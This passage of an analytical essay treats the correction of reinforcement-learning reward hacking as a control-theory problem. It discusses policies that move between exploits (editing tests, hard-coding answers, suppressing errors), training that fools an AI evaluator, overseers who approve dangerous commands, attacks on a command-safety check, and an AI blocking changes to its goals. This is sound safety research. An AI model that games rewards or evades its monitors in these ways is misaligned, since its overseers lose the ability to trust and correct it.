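The shortcut overestimates the allowable delay when the policy is still moving. At $c=0.5$ per week and $ak=0.25$, it gives a limit of 3.14 weeks, while the full model gives 2.30. If training is ten times faster, so that $a$ and $c$ both rise tenfold, the full model gives 2.96 weeks. Counting the policy's average response time, $1/c$, as extra dead time corrects the shortcut and gives 2.94 weeks for the faster policy. This correction is conservative because the policy responds gradually, and by Bernard and Crauste's theorem, a gradual lag is less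 destabilizing than dead time of the same average length.

### Why the slower side can lead

In all these equations, each side reacts to the other's present or past position. If one side instead learns what its moves eventually lead to, the ratio of their speeds also affects whose interests the outcome serves. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their data to get a better result from a model, such as loan applicants who sign up for many credit cards to raise their credit scores.

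Earlier work treated this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower picks the best response. The decision-maker always led, and agents such as the loan applicants responded at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time. They call a decision-maker proactive if it updates its model less often than the agents adapt, and reactive if it updates more often.

If a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to find the emails most likely to get through, so the filter's designers have to choose it with that response in mind. If the designers instead retrain the filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week, the number of emails that get through during the week depends on the retrained filter, not on the one the spammers saw. The spammers then become the leaders, and their best choice is the email that leads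 to the most favourable retraining.

The slower player leads because the faster one can reach its best response before the slower one moves again. Some ride-sharing drivers have used this by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logging back on.

The convergence theorem has a part for each kind of decision-maker. A proactive one can simply deploy a slightly altered model, let the agents adapt, measure the loss and adjust the model accordingly. Its average loss then approaches the best it can get as leader, provided that the loss after adaptation is a convex function of the model (roughly, it has no false minima) and that the agents respond well on average to any model that stays in place long enough. The excess loss falls as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold can take 10,000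 times as many rounds, which is impractical if every round is a training run.

A reactive decision-maker only has to approach its own best response between the agents' moves. If the agents learn from the losses they experience after that response, both sides' average losses approach those of the game in which the agents lead. This part of the theorem assumes the number of fast updates per round goes to infinity. For a proactive decision-maker, a fixed number per round can be enough if the agents improve by gradient steps and start each round where they ended the last one.

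### When both sides prefer the agents to lead

Zrnic and colleagues found that the decision-maker doesn't always want to lead. In one of their examples, a linear regression predicts an outcome from people's features. Everyone wants a high prediction and can shift their features by at most $B$. Suppose $B=2$ and the true effect of the features has size 1.

| | Decision-maker leads | Agents lead |
|---|---|---|
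| How far agents shift their features | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the model gives to features | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agents' gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Decision-maker's loss above unavoidable noise | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If the decision-maker leads, the agents use their whole budget, so the decision-maker has to choose a model that largely ignores the features. If the agents lead, they hold back, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker rely on the features even less. Both sides do better when the agents lead. At budgets of 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

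The result for logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a case belongs to a class, covers more situations. In this setting, only the agents in the negative class, such as spammers, change their features. Whatever the original data look like, neither side does worse when the agents lead, and for some data both do strictly better. In simulations of 50,000 rounds with a budget of 2, both sides clearly preferred the agents to lead when 10% or 50% of cases were positive. At 90%, or with a budget of 1, the order made no difference.

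These results cover only linear and logistic regression with simple aims for the agents. In other games, either side may prefer to lead. Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the agents can't choose their own speed. If both sides wanted to lead, each might wait indefinitely for the other to move.

### When people are slower than training

People who patch a reward between training runs change it more slowly than the policy learns, so in this framework they are the leader. They should judge a patch by the policy that training produces from it, rather than by how the new reward scores existing answers. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, the patch would have looked good on the answers the model was already giving, but training then moved the policy to the third loophole.

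A team doesn't always benefit from correcting the reward faster, because a team that changes the reward slowly can commit to it. Suppose a check reliably catches an exploit but is expensive to run. A team that reacts quickly may switch the check off as soon as the exploit disappears, and the policy can then learn the exploit again. Keeping the check on for the whole run costs more but prevents this. Beigi and colleagues saw hacking return quickly when they brought back the flawed reward.

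In the regression examples, by contrast, the decision-maker gains by reacting fast, but only because the agents anticipate its reaction and hold back. Ordinary training doesn't account for future patches, since each update raises the score under the current reward. If both the policy and the reward model are updated this way and settle at all, they settle where neither can improve by a small change while the other stays fixed, whichever is faster. A fast reward model therefore won't necessarily bring the benefit in the table. A policy that did anticipate patches might evade them instead of holding back.

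### Updating the reward during training

Several recent methods bring the reward model's learning speed close to the policy's. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both at every step. After each policy update on mathematics problems, it trains the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. A rule-based checker picks the correct solutions, and another language model turns correct solutions into incorrect ones. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right answers. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method raised average accuracy by only 0.54%.

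Cooper's reward model learns from reference answers that don't depend on the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates both models at each step, but its reward model improves itself on the policy's own responses. Wang and colleagues consider shared blind spots a typical result of such co-adaptation. These blind spots seem more likely in *The Flip Side of RLHF* than in Cooper, because a mistake common to both models produces no signal to correct it.

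*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts 1/2 from a response's score for each behaviour it shows from a list of active penalties. Every five policy steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can propose one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the list. Training continues while the larger model works, and a new penalty takes effect with the next batch.

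The method, Dynalize, has two features that would be good practice in control theory. All penalties are the same size, which limits the gain, and a separate check rejects any proposal that an active penalty already covers, so the same behaviour isn't penalized twice.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. They measured quality with benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the best score and the average over the last 50 steps.

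| Task | Fixed reward model, best | Fixed reward model, end | Dynalize, best | Dynalize, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the fixed reward model, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread the same way until there was an explicit penalty for it. The method can act only on behaviour already visible in the responses, so even this fast loop corrects with a delay.

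Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the behaviours they had found. This was a modest repair, raising the model's accuracy on test data from 78.48% to 78.61%. The next policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. With either version of the reward model, Dynalize did better than the reward model alone. The results support online correction but don't identify the best ratio of updates, because the comparison is always with a reward that stays fixed during training.

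Dynalize also drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it. This keeps the list of penalties short, but as with switching off a resource-intensive check, the behaviour could return once the penalty is gone.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied how often training received a correct signal by alternating a flawed automatic checker with an accurate one. When the flawed checker alone only stalled progress, using the accurate one every 10 steps was mostly enough to restore it. When the flawed checker alone made training collapse, occasional accurate steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one every two steps. With that much correction, the model kept the pattern that fooled the flawed checker but also reasoned correctly. The flawed checker then approved everything, so only the accurate one still influenced training.

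### Data from an older policy

Speeding up the inner loop introduces another delay. Generating long answers takes time, so many developers let some machines generate answers while others update the policy. The policy then learns from answers generated by an older version of itself, which engineers call stale data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model is still writing an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits to be used. A tight limit on staleness keeps the data fresher but leaves machines idle.

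In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much staleness GRPO can tolerate. GRPO is a common training method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The machines that generated answers received a new copy of the policy every $S$ updates, and the learning rate $\eta$ set the size of each update. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

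| Updates between copies, $S$ | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ remained stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Doubling the delay thus halves the largest safe learning rate, just as doubling the dead time halves the largest stable gain in the simplest loop, but the mechanism is probably different. In Song and colleagues' explanation, stale data push the policy further in the direction it is already drifting, until it leaves the region where the data are useful. This produces a one-way collapse rather than a growing oscillation.

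Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended on the learning rate and not on $S$. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. With $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-7}$, a test of only 200 updates would have missed the collapse. At $\eta=8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. These times are approximate because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest new copy of the policy, and they ran most settings only once. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family, tested only at $S=16$, followed the same pattern but took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate.

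Slightly stale data seem to do little harm. In *DORA* (2026), answers from the current policy were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers that were one version old. The difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the next update arrives, so more of the older answers were to hard problems. The policy improved by about 0.11% per step, so data three steps old could reduce performance by at most about 0.34%.

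Corrections can keep training stable on older data. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO collapsed when the data were 32 updates old, while a version that controls how closely gradients align remained stable. With data 16 updates old, that version reached 53.7% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh data. Other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a single limit on the size of updates works badly because staleness varies so much within the data that a limit tight enough for the oldest data slows learning from the rest.

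Data also age when developers make several updates on the same batch. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), representative runs that reused batches this way became unstable within 200 steps, while runs with one update per batch did not. The runs also differed in other settings, and eight single-update runs failed too, so reuse can't be the only cause.

A method like Dynalize has both kinds of delay. Baldo and colleagues discarded responses more than eight steps behind the current policy, but limiting the age of the data shortens only the delay in the inner loop. A new penalty still could not be added until someone or something noticed the behaviour.

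## Where the comparison fails because the optimizer adapts

A penalty that takes effect on time can still fail, because the policy may find another way to score well. Water and aircraft don't look for ways around a correction, so linear control theory doesn't account for this. The theory assumes that the plant stays the same, that the error is a number with a sign, that the sensor is trustworthy, that corrections can undo errors, and that disturbances don't depend on the controller. Each assumption fails to some degree when people correct a proxy reward.

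### Behaviour that changes with the rule governing it

Economists encountered a plant that adapts to its controller long before AI developers did. Governments used statistical models of past behaviour to predict how people would respond to new policies. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such predictions were worthless in principle. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relationships that the model estimated under the old one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

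One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. He uses figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation. A permanent 10% credit on a \$100 machine saves the firm \$10 on the purchase, but it also lowers the machine's resale value, because the next buyer could get the credit on a new one. The cost of using the machine for a year therefore falls by only \$2.90. If the credit instead usually lasts one year and returns about five years after it ends, buying while it is in effect saves \$13.10 compared with buying while it is not. A forecast that treats every credit as permanent therefore underestimates the response by a factor of 4.5, or about 7 if credits are frequent but always brief. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller factor if firms adjust gradually.

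Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, count the Lucas critique among the close relatives of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's original claim was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Developers who measure how far a trait moves when they change its reward weight face a similar problem to those economists. Their estimate describes a policy trained under the old reward, and the next patch may change what the policy responds to. The critique applies less strongly here because firms anticipate future changes and ordinary training doesn't.

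### An error with no opposite

An answer can be too long or too short, so a correction to its length has a direction and can overshoot. Many exploits have no such opposite. Wang and colleagues point out that a proxy compresses many aims into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same. Designers can then infer from a low score that something is wrong, but they can't tell from a high score whether the proof is valid or fabricated.

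Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how an AI can respond when designers forbid exploits one at a time, by switching to a similar plan that the latest penalty doesn't cover. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize a list of drugs, and it plans to research a new one. After they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin.

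Strengthening a patch doesn't help if the agent can switch to another exploit. Suppose a coding agent scores 10 by editing the tests, 9.5 by hard-coding the expected answers, 9 by suppressing error messages and 8 by honest work. A penalty of 5 on editing the tests moves the agent to hard-coding the answers, and doubling that penalty has no further effect. The agent works honestly only once there are penalties on all three exploits. Adding 2.5 points to honest work would make it score highest, but only if the reward could distinguish honest work from the exploits, and a reward that could do so reliably would be unlikely to have scored the exploits so highly.

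According to Arbital, the argument applies only if the system searches for whatever scores well, the range of possible behaviours is too rich for people to survey, and people cannot define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, designers who forbid the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. In chess, nobody can list the good moves, but the rules define a win exactly, so a chess program does not need an endless series of patches.

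*Patch resistant*, a companion article, traces the problem to two sources. Some behaviours, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal, so an agent blocked from pursuing them in one way has a reason to try another. What people want is also so complicated that the optimum of a simple proxy is almost certainly not the outcome they want most.

Experiments support the claim that closing some exploits redirects the optimizer to others. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, training moved the policy to the third, and Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model led to mostly new exploits. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against patches that remove the reason for an exploit. OpenAI removed the reward signal that had favoured goblins, so nothing pushed the model towards the next most similar creature.

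### A sensor that training can exploit

A faulty thermometer makes errors that are unrelated to the heating system's target. People who rate AI outputs also make errors, but training rewards the policy for finding them. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, compares this to an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Programs start to fail silently, and customers are no better off. The programmers don't have to intend this, because a change that hides an error earns the same bonus as one that fixes it.

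Wentworth agrees that people can probably fix the problems they can see. He objects that penalizing detected misbehaviour can make the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect, and he considers training on human feedback uniquely bad for this reason. He concedes that large organizations constantly create the same incentive without ending the world, but replies that they have so far lacked the means to end it. ChatGPT's users noticed both its flattery and its overfamiliar tone, so training on human approval doesn't hide every fault. This is weak reassurance, though, because companies can't report faults that nobody noticed.

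He adds a problem that can arise even when the AI hides nothing. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised, but that anyone could turn into a bomb. If nobody thinks to ask about bombs, testing the generator won't prompt anyone to.

Human approval seems to have exploitable weaknesses. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model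 trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, so training against it could push a policy towards disempowering responses. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer.

People who approve an agent's actions can be poor sensors even when nothing is trying to fool them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual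 approval with an automatic check. But the decline during a session suggests that asking people for more approvals makes each approval less reliable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this could become a feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that read smoothly. If developers train on those approvals, the agent learns to write confident, simplified plans, which make careful review even less likely. In control terms, the agent is a plant that changes its own sensor, the overseer, whose readings are then used to adjust the agent. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure it.

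*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) showed this exploitation in an experiment that used an AI evaluator in place of people. A model earned reward when the evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept increasing, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse.

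There is evidence that human judgement has weaknesses that would raise a policy's score if exploited, and that training can exploit an evaluator's weaknesses. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in human overseers, in which training makes their judgement worse.

### Lasting damage and disturbances that respond

In a linear loop, an equal and opposite correction cancels any error. A policy is in one way easier to restore than an aircraft, because developers can keep copies of earlier versions, but they can't undo what the policy has already changed in the world. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test could not have revealed the harm, because it took decades of large-scale use to appear. With a correction delay that long, most of the damage is done before the first correction, whatever its gain.

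People can also lose the ability to correct the optimizer. At the end of Yudkowsky's story, the AI finds a way to produce happiness by altering people's brains, but only after it has become capable enough to prevent further changes to its goal. Once it can prevent those changes, no choice of gain or delay helps.

The last assumption is that disturbances don't depend on how well the controller corrects for them. A pilot's skill at correcting for gusts of wind doesn't make the gusts stronger. But *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a case where this assumption fails. The government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, but once there are houses, its best choice is to build dams. People know this, so they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams. Each decision is right at the time, yet everyone would have been better off if the government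 had banned building on the plain.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory can't apply to economic planning when people form rational expectations. A reinforcement-learning policy that doesn't anticipate patches has no such expectations, so their conclusion doesn't carry over to ordinary training. It would apply to a policy that predicts what the people correcting it will notice and how they will respond, and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

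### Three ways that repeated patching can turn out

If patches redirect a policy, the result may be oscillation, but developers may instead fix a finite number of exploits until none is left, or face new ones for as long as they keep training. They could distinguish these outcomes by recording which exploits appear, when each one starts and when a patch stops it.

| Outcome | What the record would show | What a shorter correction delay would do |
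|---|---|---|
| Oscillation around a target | The same trait, alternately too strong and too weak | Reduce the swings or end them |
| Exhaustion of a finite list | Different exploits at longer and longer intervals | Reach the end of the list sooner |
| An unending series | Different exploits at a steady or rising rate | Leave fewer exploits open at a time |

For an unending series, the number of open exploits follows from Little's law, a theorem about queues that John Little proved in 1961:

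$$L=\lambda W.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average rate at which new exploits appear, $W$ is the average time each one stays open, and $L$ is the average number open. If two new exploits appear each week and each stays open for three weeks, six are open on average. The result holds for any pattern of arrivals, provided the long-run averages exist. It involves no gain or overshoot, so an average of six exploits would be open even if every patch were exactly right.

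The number of open exploits would still go up and down. If new exploits appear independently and at random, the number open will be from 2 to 11 about 96% of the time. Somebody who expects delay-induced oscillation could easily mistake this random variation for it and weaken the patches, which would only keep the exploits open longer.

Halving the time each exploit stays open halves the average number open, to three. Preventing half of the exploits has the same effect. But if exploits appear faster than a team can close them, the backlog grows, each exploit stays open longer, and there is no steady average. Anthropic's August 2026 post describes such a case, in which loopholes appeared faster than anyone could filter or fix them.

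Patches can also create exploits. Suppose that patches open one new exploit for every two applied, on average, for example because a new automatic check has faults of its own. This raises the total from the two exploits a week that arise independently to four a week, and twelve are open on average. If each patch opens an average of one new exploit or more, the number grows without limit. This is also a kind of instability, but it depends on how many exploits each patch creates, so shortening the delay does not prevent it.

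A policy may instead use one exploit at a time, as in the story about drugs. If it takes training a week to find the next exploit and it takes people three weeks to close it, an exploit is open 75% of the time. Cutting the correction delay to one week lowers that to 50%.

When the list of exploits is finite, the record of discoveries can mislead. Longer intervals between discoveries could mean that few exploits remain, or that people and monitors have become worse at finding them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether overseers catch them. If they still do, the longer intervals are better evidence that few exploits remain. Even then, the list may be complete only for the current model. *Patch resistant* warns that anything developers had to patch until it worked will probably break at a higher level of capability, when new options become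 available.

### Controllers that learn, and controllers built for the worst case

Control theory has methods for plants that change. An adaptive controller estimates the plant's properties while it runs and retunes itself, as when a cruise control estimates how heavily a car is loaded. Designers could likewise measure how strongly the policy responded to each patch and size the next one accordingly.

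Economists tried something similar by re-estimating their models as new data came in. Lucas agreed that this improves short-term forecasts, but it gives little information about the effects of a new kind of economic policy. Kydland and Prescott examined what happens when a government keeps re-estimating and adjusting while people keep adapting to it. In most of their examples the two sides settled, though not at the best outcome. In some plausible examples they never did, and the government's attempts to stabilize the economy made it less stable. So adaptive control should often help with a policy that only adapts to the current reward. But if the policy can detect that its response is being measured, it can influence the estimate, and the method is no longer justified.

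In robust control, the engineer specifies a range within which the plant may vary and designs a controller that works for the worst case in that range, without trying to learn the plant. The guarantee holds even against a policy that models its corrector, because deliberate opposition within the range can't be worse than the worst case. But it is hard to specify the range for a policy that can discover behaviours nobody has thought of. Multiplying a limit on the optimizer's speed by the interval between reviews gives a similar guarantee about how far it can move between reviews, which fails if the optimizer can exceed the assumed speed.

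Anchoring training to a reference policy enforces a range instead of assuming one. It requires no list of exploits, so a new exploit doesn't automatically defeat it. But its effectiveness depends heavily on the measure of distance. Suppose the reference policy would take some disastrous action once in a trillion answers, and the trained policy takes it once in ten thousand. The usual KL divergence rises by less than 0.002 nats, too little for any ordinary penalty to prevent the change. The chi-squared divergence, which did better in the experiments on correlated proxies, comes to about 10,000. But in practice developers estimate both divergences from samples of the policy's answers, and such a rare action would seldom appear in them.

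Anchoring can therefore still work when the policy models its corrector, but it also requires that the reference policy be safe and that harmful behaviour look different from the reference policy's behaviour.

### Patches that generalize and correctors that improve

In a comment on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano largely accepted Yudkowsky's argument but doubted that it would matter. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes some goal and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looks hopeless. Baldo and colleagues' Dynalize, with its growing list of penalties, now does something quite close to this, though its short training runs are far from the setting that worried Yudkowsky.

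A better patch would cover exploits that the people who wrote it have not seen. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer most of the restrictions people want from enough examples, without learning to manipulate the people who supply them. One commenter gives the discouraging example of Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, which repeatedly found a new strategy close to the blocked one when the organizers of a naval war game changed the rules. Another commenter argues more hopefully that people who patch present-day chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches.

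Anthropic has tested one such patch to the automatic check that decides whether Claude Code may run a command. After the safety organization Apollo Research attacked the check, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The check now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

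This is good evidence that a patch can generalize, at least to similar attacks. However, the unseen attacks were not designed to beat the strengthened check, and a policy in training would keep searching for the remaining 7%. A general patch makes that search harder but is not guaranteed to stop a policy that can predict where the patch fails.

Correctors can improve with AI as well. In the study of dangerous commands, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions, so it is a better sensor than a tired person. But *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Telling judges to ignore all prior information isn't a simple remedy, because it could also remove helpful corrections.

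*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that improving an evaluator gives better results as long as the agent doesn't change how much the evaluator covers. It conjectures that once an agent can produce work that is harder to assess, it may reduce that coverage faster than people can extend it. If this is right, better correctors help only while they improve faster than the policy's ability to mislead them, and applying the same AI advances to both the correctors and the policy doesn't ensure that.

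If a policy models its corrector, the most promising correctors are those whose readings the policy can't influence. In the meta-evaluation experiment, the small share of problems with known answers provided such readings for mathematics. Open-ended work has no list of correct answers, so developers would need something comparable, such as independent checks of what an agent actually did. Even then, training could favour good behaviour only on the kinds of problem that have such a check, unless the policy can't tell which kinds those are.

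Kydland and Prescott proposed committing to a rule in advance, such as a ban on building in the flood plain. A team makes the same kind of commitment when it keeps a reliable check in place for a whole training run. The policy may learn exactly how the check works, so doing what the team wants must be the only way to pass it.
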